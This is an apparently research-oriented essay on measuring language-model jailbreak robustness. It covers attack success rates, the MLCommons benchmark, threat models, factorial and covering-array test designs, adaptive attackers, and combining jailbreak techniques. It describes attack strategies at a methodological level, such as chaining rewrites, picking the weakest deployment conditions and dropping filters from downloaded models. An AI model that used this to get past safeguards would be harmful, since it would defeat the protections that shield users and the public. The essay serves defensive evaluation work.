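# Testing jailbreak robustness under combined conditions

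## What a standard jailbreak test measures

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. Users have found many ways to reword, disguise or repeat a request until the model answers one it would otherwise refuse. These methods are called jailbreaks, and a jailbreak test measures how often they work. A tester takes a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each, sends the resulting prompts to the model and counts the harmful answers, usually reporting the result as a single percentage.

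### Safeguards and the ways round them

Most safeguards against harmful answers are refusal training, filters or monitors. Refusal training changes the model itself. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. In adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to resist them. Filters are separate from the model and are often small classifiers when used on inputs. An input filter screens a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the user. Monitors check a running system for signs of misuse, and some examine the model's internal computations as well as its text. Developers combine these measures because each sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,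 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

Defences also differ in where they act. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five stages: before the prompt reaches the model, in the system prompt, in the model's weights, while the answer is being written, and after it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages, usually from the company deploying it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) draws a cruder distinction that matters more for interpreting a test score, between model-level defences, which change the model or its instructions, and system-level defences, which add something around the model. One product may use a model with no filters and another may use the same model with several, so a score for the model alone may not hold for both.

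The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines jailbreaking in terms of prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Testers need a slightly wider definition, in which a jailbreak is any input or procedure that gets a model to give harmful help its safeguards should have prevented. This definition also covers asking the same question fifty times and retraining a model until it stops refusing, neither of which requires a specially designed prompt.

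### From goal to score

A test starts with a set of goals, each a harmful request in its plain form. The attack turns a goal into the text the model receives, perhaps by setting it inside a story or translating it into another language. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. In Xu and colleagues' formal version of this process, the judge compares the response with the original goal rather than the attacked version, because the attack may have changed the wording too much for a comparison to make sense.

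Researchers disagree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as a success only if it both breaks the safety policy and addresses the goal of the request. If a model answers a disguised request with unrelated offensive text, the attack fails by this standard, though a judge that checked only for policy violations would score it as a jailbreak.

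The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the judge finds a success. The figure is incomplete without an attempt budget, which is the number of responses the attacker may draw for each goal before the attack counts as failed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a definition that comes to this, with K as the attempt budget:

ASR = (goals with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all goals)

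Suppose a tester has 100 goals. She first sends all of them to the model in plain form, and the judge marks 4 responses as harmful. She then applies one attack to every goal and sends each attacked version once, and the judge marks 22. The ASR is 22% at a budget of one attempt, against a baseline of 4%. Next she allows five attempts per goal, with the same model and attack. Say the judge marks 110 of the 500 responses as harmful, spread across 40 goals. The share of harmful responses is still 22%, but the ASR is now 40%, because a goal counts as a success if any of its five attempts produces a harmful response.

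Published papers do not all use the same denominator. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the number of goals, while Mazeika and colleagues take one harmful behaviour at a time and divide by the number of attack prompts written for it. From the 500 responses above, one paper could report an attack success rate of 22% and another could report 40%.

Some testers set a threshold as well as reporting a percentage. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as an attack whose ASR exceeds 75% in at least one domain of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The reasoning is that a reusable attack that works on most goals in a domain gives an attacker dependable help there. An attack with a 22% ASR falls far short of this threshold, but it is enough for an attacker who cares about only one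 goal if that goal is among the 22% it works on.

### The default condition

This procedure keeps nearly everything fixed. The tester in the example left her model in its ordinary state, with no special system prompt, no tools, a single message with no conversation before it, and the weights as the developer released them. This is the default condition, which most benchmarks use. She also kept the same judge, the same limit on answer length and the same sampling settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

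Timm and colleagues list the regions of a model's input that an attack can act on: the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's main message, tool definitions and results, and any follow-up messages. In the default condition, the attack can act only on the main message.

The usual notation omits this choice. Researchers write the score as ASR(model, attack), and leaderboards report it as though it depended on nothing else. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim et al., 2026), which studies system prompts, adds a third argument for the state the model is in, giving ASR(model, attack, state). The usual score is then ASR(model, attack, default), which covers only one of many possible states. The paper uses "state" only for what earlier context has set up, but the term can also cover tools, the number of turns and even altered weights,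 provided that "model" still means the named release listed on a leaderboard.

In experimental design, a factor is anything the tester varies, such as the system prompt or the number of turns, and each value it can take is a setting. A cell is a combination of one setting for every factor, so five factors with two settings each make 32 cells. One of these is the default condition, and five differ from it in a single factor. The remaining 26 are compound conditions, which differ from the default in two or more factors. A shop's customer-service assistant runs under a compound condition because it has company instructions, long chats and access to order records.

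### A current example: the MLCommons benchmark

Two benchmarks from 2024 did much to establish the habit of fixing everything except the attack. HarmBench covered 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller set of 100 behaviours and fixed the judge, system prompts and sampling settings.

In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 264 seed prompts (their term for goals), 24 for each of eleven categories of harm. To find the seeds, they tested about 12,000 candidates on 12 models. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two models and a safe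 one from as many of the others as possible, and two reviewers picked the final 24 in each category. This screening ensures that each seed asks for something harmful and leaves some refusal for an attack to overcome, but it also makes the seeds a non-random sample of harmful requests.

Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks from existing work and analysed eleven, dropping one because of a limitation in their automated judge. They sent every seed to every model in both plain and attacked form, always as a single message with no conversation history. The share of responses that were unsafe rose from 11.08% for plain seeds to 18.65% for attacked ones. These percentages pool responses over models and attacks, so the 18.65% is not an ASR over goals in the sense above.

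The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, which is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share of safe responses to attacked ones. Here it is 88.92% minus 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. The measure dates from version 0.5 of the benchmark. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presented it as a way to compare a model's safety in normal use with its safety under attack. The rate of harmful answers under attack isn't enough for that comparison, because it would be 19% both for a model that gives harmful answers to 18% of plain requests and for one that gives them to 1%, even though the attacks affect the second model far more.

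The average gap of 7.57 points describes neither the smaller models nor the larger ones. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters each, had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues treat this contrast as preliminary because they tested so few models. The change also varied by category of harm. The unsafe share for violent crimes rose the most, from 1.56% to 16.67%, though the baseline is only 3 of 192 responses (24 seeds on each of eight models). The unsafe share for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most refusal to undo in the categories that models refuse most reliably.

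Pooling over attacks has a similar effect. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that impose a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for the other categories with reported results were between 12.0% and 14.9%. An attacker who knew this would choose the more effective attacks and could expect a higher success rate than the pooled 18.65%.

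Surprisingly, three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative resilience gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations but say they cannot tell from their data which is right.

- The model may have failed to decode, interpret or follow the transformed prompt, and so produced something harmless.
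- The judge, whose error rates were still above the group's own target, may have failed to understand an obfuscated response and passed it as safe.
- The model may have recognised the attack as an attack and refused it on that ground, whatever the request inside.

It matters which of these explanations is right. If the model could not read the prompt, a more capable successor that can read it may not be safe under that attack. If the judge missed harmful content, the true gap may not be negative. Recognising attacks is a real defence, but a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless prompts of the same shape. Maple and colleagues therefore want resilience scores read alongside capability scores, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe."

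Even a sound negative gap is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the gap is a net figure. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 10 of 100 plain goals. Under attack, it might refuse 8 of those 10 but give harmful answers to 3 goals that it used to refuse. Its harmful answers fall from 10 to 5, so the resilience gap is minus 5 points. But an attacker who sends both the plain and the attacked version of each request can now get harmful answers to 13 goals instead of 10, so the model is less safe against that attacker even though its score has improved.

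Maple and colleagues state that version 1.0 excludes attacks that unfold over several turns, tools, agents and images. It also excludes modified weights, poisoned training data, attempts to extract the system prompt, and any attack that needs access to the model's internals. The attacks are all static, meaning that the tester fixes them in advance, so none adapts to the target model's responses. The group describes these limits as the scope of one release, not of the whole programme.

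### Why testers keep the test narrow

There are good reasons to accept such limits, most obviously cost. Running all 32 cells of the small design above would cost 32 times as much as running one, even with only one attack and five factors. Chao and colleagues wanted a pipeline that was "fast, lightweight, inexpensive" and that a researcher could run through cloud services without owning specialised hardware. A test that only a large company can afford will have few independent users. Data can also be thin even in a single condition. In the MLCommons figures, the baseline for violent crimes rests on three responses.

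Repeatability is another reason to keep a standard test simple. JailbreakBench sets the sampling temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's answers, and archives the attack prompts, so that a second laboratory can rerun the test and check the result. Each added component, such as a live tool or a simulated user, is something else that laboratory has to reproduce.

HarmBench provides the best evidence that results from different jailbreak tests are hard to compare. It counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. It also found that the maximum length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardised, could by itself change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge worked by matching keywords. A tester who changes the system prompt, the tools and the judge all at once therefore cannot tell which of them changed the score. The MLCommons design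 avoids this problem by sending the same seed to the same model under the same settings, with and without the attack, so the resilience gap, whatever its other faults, isolates the effect of the attack.

The narrow test is reasonable, but its result can mislead when used to answer a broader question. A school choosing a chatbot wants to know how often its pupils will get a harmful answer when the system prompt contains the school's own instructions and the conversation has run for an hour. A developer worried about weapons wants to know whether a patient attacker can find any attack that works dependably. An ASR from the default condition does not directly estimate either of these. It will be too low for the school if ordinary instructions and long conversations weaken refusals that hold up in a single message. It may also be too high, because a finished product can have filters that the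 bare model lacked, and Maple and colleagues expect systems with such guardrails to resist better than models alone.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, and argue that many published conclusions rest on comparisons of unlike things. Comparing a score from default settings with real use has the same problem, so we need to know when such a score misleads and in which direction.

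## Choosing the conditions and the combinations to run

The school and the weapons developer need different numbers from the same model, and a tester who varies conditions before choosing which number to estimate may end up with neither. She has to decide first what the rate should estimate, then which factors to vary, and then which combinations of those factors to run.

### The threat model behind a rate

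Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers first write down a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. Success criteria define which responses count as harmful help with a given goal. A goal distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets. The conditions cover the rest of the attack, including what the attacker knows, what she may change and what resources she has. The tester also needs a rule for turning several responses to one goal into a single verdict, such as "at least one success in five attempts". Together, the threat model and this rule define the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from the distribution under those conditions. This probability is the estimand, the quantity that the measured ASR should estimate.

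The estimand can't be observed directly. The success criteria describe what an expert applying the written policy would decide, and the judge is a cheaper substitute for that expert. The list of goals is also a substitute, and sometimes a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each kind of use that AI companies' policies forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

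They set two requirements for comparing one ASR with another. Conceptual coherence means the two estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate an incoherent comparison with published results in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 responses for each goal and in effect needed only one of them to work, while the other drew a single response. If a model gives a harmful answer to some goal once in every hundred tries, an attack with 392 draws will succeed on that goal 98% of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The two rates therefore can't show which attack is better. A comparison can also be invalid even when both rates estimate the same quantity. In another of their examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge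 is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

Both requirements apply within a compound test, which compares cells. Suppose a tester allows one attempt in the single-message cells but lets a simulated attacker try ten rewordings in the long-conversation cells. The attempt budget then changes along with the length, so the difference between the cells does not estimate the effect of length. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt as one of the target system's settings, which makes their framework easy to apply to most of the factors here. They leave out attacks that alter a model's weights, which they say need a different set-up.

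### Average risk, the worst cell and the cost of a success

At least three quantities are worth estimating with a compound test. Let p(c) be the attack success rate (ASR) in cell c, and let w(c) be the share of harmful requests that reach the model in that cell.

- Average risk over real deployments is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all cells.
- The worst reachable cell is the largest p(c) among the cells that the attacker can get into.
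- The cost of finding a success is the number of attempts, or the money or time, that an attacker with a stated strategy spends before something works.

The average risk and the attack success rate (ASR) in the worst cell can differ widely. Suppose 90% of a product's harmful requests arrive in the default condition, where the ASR is 2%. Another 9% arrive in a cell with an ASR of 10%, and the last 1% in a cell with an ASR of 60%. The average risk is 3.3%, while the worst cell's ASR is 60%. If attempts are independent and all goals are equally easy, an attacker confined to the default condition needs 50 attempts on average to succeed, and one who can reach the third cell needs fewer than two. If the developer halves the ASR in the default condition, the average risk falls to 2.4%, but the worst cell's ASR stays at 60%.

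Real goals vary in difficulty, so the number of attempts an attacker needs is the hardest of these measures to summarise. If the attacker never reaches a goal, that number is not finite, so it is safer to report the share of goals reached within a given number of attempts than the average number of attempts.

An attacker can try the same goal in several cells, so she may succeed on more goals than she would in the worst cell alone. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines union coverage as the share of goals on which at least one tested variant succeeds. When union coverage is well above the highest success rate of any single variant, the variants are succeeding on different goals.

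Security researchers often disregard how much computing power an attack needs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives its attackers ample computing power and studies whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. By its standard, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not deeply secure. That standard is right for a developer worried about well-funded attackers. A school might reasonably accept a lower one, since its pupils are unlikely to have that much computing power.

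### Which cells an attacker can reach

The attacker controls some factors, the deployer controls others, and some vary by chance. A factor can fall into different groups in different products, as this comparison of typical arrangements shows.

| Factor | Hosted chatbot | Company's agent built on an API, outside user | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, number of turns, number of attempts | Attacker, within usage limits | Attacker, within the company's limits | Attacker |
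| System prompt | Provider | Company | Attacker |
| Tools | Provider, with some choice for the user | Company | Attacker |
| Model version | Provider, with some choice for the user | Company | Attacker |
| Filters and monitors | Provider | Provider and company | Attacker can leave them out |
| Weights | Provider | Provider | Attacker |
| Random choice of words | Chance | Chance | Chance, unless the attacker removes it |

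An API is the interface through which a company's software sends requests to a provider's model. The middle column assumes that the attacker is a member of the public using the company's agent. If the attacker is the API customer, she writes the system prompt, defines the tools and, if the provider sells fine-tuning, fine-tunes the model. Chance also includes whatever a search tool returns, unless the attacker planted the page. Attackers also differ in what they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the finished text.

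How the tester should handle each factor depends on its group. For factors that vary by chance, she should repeat the test and average the results. If the deployer controls a factor, she can fix it at its real setting or weight the settings by how often deployers use them. If the attacker controls it, an average is usually the wrong summary, because the attacker will pick the setting that best suits the attack.

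A grid of five attacks, five system prompts, three tool set-ups, three conversation lengths and three model versions has 675 cells. On a hosted chatbot with one system prompt, one tool set-up and one version, an attacker can choose only the attack and the conversation length, so she can reach 15 cells. If menus also let her choose the tools and the version, she can reach 135. An outside user of a company's agent can also reach 15, though probably a different 15. An API customer with access to all three versions can reach all 675, and so can anyone who has downloaded the weights. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model and reach cells outside the grid.

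A developer that sells one model to many companies has a harder testing problem than any of those companies. Each product may expose only 15 cells, but an attacker looking for help with a weapon can try every product and keep using the weakest.

Benchmarks don't always test the conditions that attackers could create. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the prompt, though anyone can download the models they tested. Their scores measure what an attacker could do through a website that hosts one of these models, but not most of what an attacker could do after downloading it.

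### Paying for some of the cells

With 100 goals and five responses to each, every cell requires 500 responses, and the whole grid requires 337,500. A common way to reduce this number is to pick a baseline cell and change one factor at a time. That takes 15 cells (the baseline and 14 variations), or 7,500 responses. If the baseline is the default condition, the design contains no compound conditions.

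Running all 675 cells is a full factorial design. It measures the ASR for every combination, so it can locate the worst cell in the grid. It can also separate each factor's effect from the interactions, which are the parts of combined effects that the separate effects do not predict. If one attack adds 10 points to the ASR and one system prompt adds 5, we would expect the two together to add 15. If they add 40, the interaction is 25 points. The design uses responses efficiently because each one contributes to the estimate for every factor. Each attack appears in 135 cells, so its average is based on 67,500 responses. This approach is practical for smaller grids. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), which studies manipulative phrasing, crossed one system-level factor with four styles of user prompt, ran all 32 combinations and estimated each factor's average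 effect on outcomes such as deference and factual accuracy.

A fractional factorial runs a subset of the grid, chosen so that the most important effects can still be estimated. For example, a tester with five two-setting factors could run only the 16 of 32 cells in which an even number of factors differ from the default. Each factor's own effect is then confounded with the interaction of the other four, meaning that the two effects cannot be separated. Each two-factor interaction is likewise confounded with the interaction of the other three factors. This distorts the estimates little if the three- and four-factor interactions are small. Cutting the design to eight cells confounds the factors' own effects with two-factor interactions, so it is a poor choice if the tester suspects that combinations matter.

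*TCARD* (2026) shows how few of the possible combinations such a design can test. It screened 15 optional prompt components, with exactly three in each prompt, which allows 455 combinations. It tested 21 prompts, each on the same 200 mathematics problems. A design of this size can identify components that matter on average. But each prompt contains only three pairs of components, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 pairs never occur.

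A covering array of strength t includes every combination of settings for any t factors in at least one cell. Testers call strength 2 pairwise coverage. In the 675-cell grid, the attacks and system prompts form 25 pairs, and each cell can hold only one of these pairs, so pairwise coverage needs at least 25 cells. Wan and Wang (2026) use the same argument in *M3-Test* for a grid with two five-valued factors.

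Here too, 25 cells are enough to cover every pair of settings. The attacks (a) and system prompts (b) are each numbered from 0 to 4, and each of the 25 combinations of attack and system prompt gets one cell. The remainder when a + b is divided by 5 determines the tool set-up, the remainder for a + 2b determines the conversation length, and the remainder for a + 3b determines the model version. These three conditions have only three settings each, so some remainders share a setting. The 25 cells require 12,500 responses, under 4% of the full grid.

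For n factors with v settings each, the number of tests in an array of strength t grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, so adding factors adds few tests but raising the strength adds many. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows an array that covers all three-way combinations of ten yes-or-no factors in 13 tests, where the full grid has 1,024. In the running example, three-way coverage needs at least 75 cells and four-way coverage at least 225. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's software accepts constraints, which lets a tester exclude cells that no attacker can reach.

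Testers have already proposed these arrays for safety work. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) generates unsafe prompts from 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, and suggests pairwise or three-way coverage to limit the number of combinations. Pairwise coverage would need at least 84 of the 420 combinations, but three-way coverage would need all 420 because there are only three factors.

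### What a covering array confounds

The 25-cell array runs each pair of attack and system prompt once, so each pair is tested with only one tool set-up, one conversation length and one model version. Suppose one cell has an ASR of 45% and the rest are near 10%. The cause might be the combination of attack and system prompt, the combination of attack and tools, or three of the settings together. It can't be identified from these results, because the grid has 14 separate effects and 76 two-factor interaction terms. With the baseline, that makes 91 unknowns, far too many for 25 cells to determine. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a similar point about deep learning in general, where covering arrays have been used to diversify tests, not to model or predict how interactions affect behaviour.

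A follow-up can narrow down the cause by running the suspicious cell's 14 neighbours, each of which differs from it in one factor. This takes another 7,000 responses. If the ASR drops sharply when the tools change but not when the model version changes, the tools are part of the explanation and the version probably isn't. The array and the follow-up together require 19,500 responses, still under 6% of the grid.

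If new cells are easy to set up, the tester can spread her responses more thinly instead. The same 12,500 responses would give each of the 675 cells 18 or 19. Each pair of attack and system prompt would still receive about 500, but these would come from 27 cells and so average over the tools, lengths and versions. She could then estimate all the two-factor interactions, provided she balances the goals across cells. But she could not measure any single cell precisely, so she could not tell which is worst. Covering arrays make more sense when each cell takes a lot of work to build, for example because it needs a working set of tools or a scripted hour of conversation.

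Random sampling is well suited to estimating average risk. If the tester draws cells with probabilities that match real use, the sample's mean ASR is an unbiased estimate of the average. Neither a covering array nor a search can offer this. For instance, the folding in the array above puts some tool set-ups in ten cells and another in five, regardless of how often people use them. Sampling is also practical when the full set is too large to list, and FAR.AI samples composed attacks. However, sampling can easily miss failures that occur in only a few cells. Twenty-five cells drawn with equal probability from the 675 have about a 65% chance of including any particular pair of attack and system prompt, and under a 4% chance of including any particular cell.

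Adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to run next, moving towards cells or attacks where jailbreaks have begun to succeed. It is the natural design for finding the worst reachable cell. A log of the search also gives an estimate of the effort a jailbreak takes, though only for an attacker who searches in the same way. Because the search favours cells that looked vulnerable, their average success rate is not an estimate of average risk. A search that finds no successful attack may have been too weak to find one.

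### Whether a few factors explain most failures

Pairwise coverage is useful only if failures usually need no more than two conditions, which is often true of ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo used 329 error reports from a large NASA data system to count how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. One condition was enough for 68% of the failures, two or fewer were enough for 93%, and none needed more than four. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues compares six kinds of software. One or two conditions could trigger 53% of failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance program with deliberately planted errors, the lowest share of the six, and 97% in medical devices, the highest. No failure needed more than six conditions.

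NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and notes that testing based on it cannot guarantee finding every defect. The 2010 guide warns that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. The data also have gaps. For medical devices, only 109 of 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions involved.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to language models. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their claim to software whose inputs take a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A system prompt is free text, so testing five of them covers very few of the possibilities, and a conversation is a sequence of events. Testers can handle order to some extent with sequence covering arrays. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025),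 Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used six of the 24 possible orders of four answer options and found questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer changed with the order. However, an hour-long conversation is a much more complex sequence than a list of four answer options.

The likely explanation for the rule in software doesn't apply to language models either. The NIST guide points out that programs contain few branches that depend on many variables. In a sample of avionics code, 94% of the branching conditions involved only one or two. A language model has no such list of conditions, and any part of its input can affect any later word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) offers indirect evidence on both sides. It found that models encode only a small number of strong interactions among the parts of an input, which favours the rule. But these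 interactions were highly unstable between prompt templates with the same meaning, so a pair of settings that causes a failure in one wording might be harmless in another.

The closest study to a direct test is Wan and Wang's, which covers questions about images rather than jailbreaks. They damaged the images in five ways and the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, which gives 400 joint conditions. They ran four small open-weight models on 1,500 questions under every condition. Because they had results for every combination, they could simulate any smaller design and count what it would have missed.

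Testing one channel at a time missed many failures. The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly in undamaged form and in all 40 single-channel tests, but 26% to 29% of those questions failed in at least one joint condition. This happened even though fewer than 0.6% of the joint responses to those questions were wrong. Wan and Wang then gave each design 25 joint tests per question and counted how many of the affected questions it found. Across the four models, random choice found 40% to 46% and pairwise arrays found 51% to 57% on average. Testing the strongest damage first found 61% to 68%, and an order learned from the other models' failures found 66% to 80%.

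If one pair of settings had been enough to break each affected question, every pairwise array would have found all of them. So for at least two-fifths of these questions, the failure depended on three or four settings at once. The comparison somewhat understates how well pairwise arrays perform, because Wan and Wang had already excluded every question that failed a single-channel test, which removed many of the simpler failures. Still, a tester who has complete results from earlier models would do better to use them than an array. A tester without such results doesn't have this advantage, because collecting them from the other three models took more than 300,000 calls.

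Covering arrays will probably work less well for jailbreak tests than they did in this study. Wan and Wang's models always chose the most probable next word, and a rerun of the Qwen models' failures reproduced about 90% of them. A deployed chatbot usually samples its words at random, so a combination that can produce a harmful answer may pass a test by chance. If a combination draws a harmful answer to some goal 10% of the time, five repeats will miss it 59% of the time. One run of a combination usually settles whether conventional software has a fault, but with a model it gives only an estimate, and how many repeats make that estimate good enough is a separate statistical question. Strongest-first testing also transfers poorly, because system prompts have no natural order of strength.

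I think this evidence supports using pairwise arrays only for screening. A pairwise array is a sensible way to look for problems on a small budget, but a clean result is weak evidence that the other 650 cells are safe.

### A fixed grid against an attacker who adapts

Even the full grid of 675 cells tests only five static attacks. An adaptive attacker can use the same five and revise them whenever the model refuses, so with the same access and enough attempts, she can do at least as well as the best static attack. The highest ASR in the grid is therefore a lower bound on hers, leaving aside sampling error and the judge's mistakes.

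The bound can be very loose. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported ASRs near zero, and their adaptive attacks reached ASRs above 90% against most of the 12. If the worst cell in a grid has an ASR of 5%, you can't tell from the grid whether the adaptive rate is 6% or 95%.

Even full coverage of the combinations includes only the attacks on the tester's own list, so it misses any she left out. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *RACC* that fixed sets of jailbreak prompts have no principled measure of completeness. They propose measuring how widely a set of prompts activates safety-related patterns in the model's internal computations. This can reveal that a test set is full of near-duplicates, but it requires access to those internals and scores only existing prompts.

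Static grids are useful for estimating average risk where most misuse comes from people copying known attacks, and for finding which conditions weaken a model's refusals. To find the worst cell or estimate the resources a successful attack requires, the tester has to use part of her budget for adaptive attacks. She should start with the cells that have the highest static ASRs and add a few randomly chosen cells that looked safe, because a cell that resists five fixed attacks may still fail against a sixth designed for it.

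## Combining attack techniques with one another

An attacker facing a resistant model can combine techniques she already has. The combination may succeed more often than its parts, less often or about as often. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tested combinations in 2023, in an early study of why safety training fails. Two larger studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well combinations work. In one, most pairs of techniques did no better than the stronger technique alone. In the other, attacks assembled at random from a set of components reliably broke two of four leading models.

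### Tests of synergy

A combination of techniques shows synergy when it succeeds more often than a stated baseline predicts, interference when it succeeds less often, and neither when the difference is within measurement error. Several baselines are reasonable, and the same result can count as synergy under one and interference under another.

Suppose two techniques each succeed on 10% of goals and their combination succeeds on 19%. The combination passes the simplest test, which is to beat the better of its components, by nine percentage points. But an attacker with both techniques could also send two separate messages, one using each, and count the goal as reached if either works. If the techniques succeed independently, both fail on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of goals, so the attacker reaches the other 19%. The combination does no better than these separate attempts.

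The two techniques are unlikely to succeed independently, because a goal that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. If each succeeds on ten of 100 goals, the share of goals on which at least one succeeds is 10% if they are the same ten goals and 20% if none overlap. A tester therefore has to count this share goal by goal from her own results. Trying the techniques separately also uses two responses per goal, while combining them uses only one, so a fair comparison gives the combination a second response.

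A statistician would more likely test for an interaction between the two techniques, which takes one more measurement, the success rate for the plain goals, and a choice of scale. Adding effects in percentage points is easy to follow, but the sum can exceed 100%. Analysts of yes-or-no outcomes therefore often work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures, so that a rate of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Two techniques have no interaction on the log-odds scale if each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present. The prediction for the combination is then:

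odds(both) = odds(first) × odds(second) ÷ odds(plain)

In the example, what each scale predicts for the combination depends on how often the plain goals succeed.

| ASR on plain goals | Predicted by adding percentage points | Predicted on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 55% |
| 5% | 15% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a baseline of 1%, the observed 19% exactly matches the prediction from adding points and is far below the log-odds prediction. The same four measurements therefore show no interaction in points but strong interference in log-odds. With a baseline of 5%, they show synergy in points and no interaction in log-odds. Both scales show synergy only in the last row, where neither technique has any effect by itself. The log-odds formula also fails when a model refuses every plain goal, because it then divides by zero. This is a practical problem with current models,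 which in FAR.AI's tests refused almost every plain request about chemistry and explosives.

The right test depends on what is being estimated. An attacker who expects the provider to block her account after one attempt needs to know which attack is best, so the right comparison is between the combination and its better component. If she has many attempts, she can run every attack, and the combination helps only if it succeeds on requests where both components fail on their own. The log-odds test is for a researcher who wants to know whether one technique changes how well the other works.

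Average rates can also hide whether a combination reaches new goals, which is what matters to an attacker with many attempts. If one technique or the other had already reached each of the 19 goals that the combination reaches, she gains nothing by combining them. If 12 of the 19 are new, she gains 12 goals, even though the combination's ASR is no higher than the union's.

### A direct test of 132 pairs

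Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple transformations. Each transformation instructed a language model to rewrite a request, for example by translating it or disguising its wording. In each pair, the second transformation rewrote the output of the first. They used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public list, and targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

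Most of the transformations were weak by themselves. The average ASR across all of them was 11.9% on the DeepSeek model, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. One strong technique reached 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6% on the same models, and without it the averages fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

A pair of transformations had to pass two checks to count as a success. The completeness check required the final prompt to still show traces of both transformations, since the second rewrite can erase the first. Language-model classifiers checked for each transformation and matched hand labels about 92% of the time. Each prompt needs two of these classifications, so if the errors are independent, about one prompt in six has at least one wrong classification. The validity check required the pair's ASR, counted over the complete prompts only, to exceed the ASR of each transformation alone. A response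 counted towards the ASR only if it was unsafe and served the original goal.

Before applying the validity check, Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts was below the median for that model. For the DeepSeek model, the median was 134 of 520. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both checks. No pair improved on its components on all three models.

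Adding the strong technique to a weak one usually raised the weak one's ASR, but the pair's ASR was lower than the strong technique's alone. However, one table in the paper marks a pair containing the strong technique as a gain on all three models, which is consistent with the text only if the table counts gains over the weaker technique.

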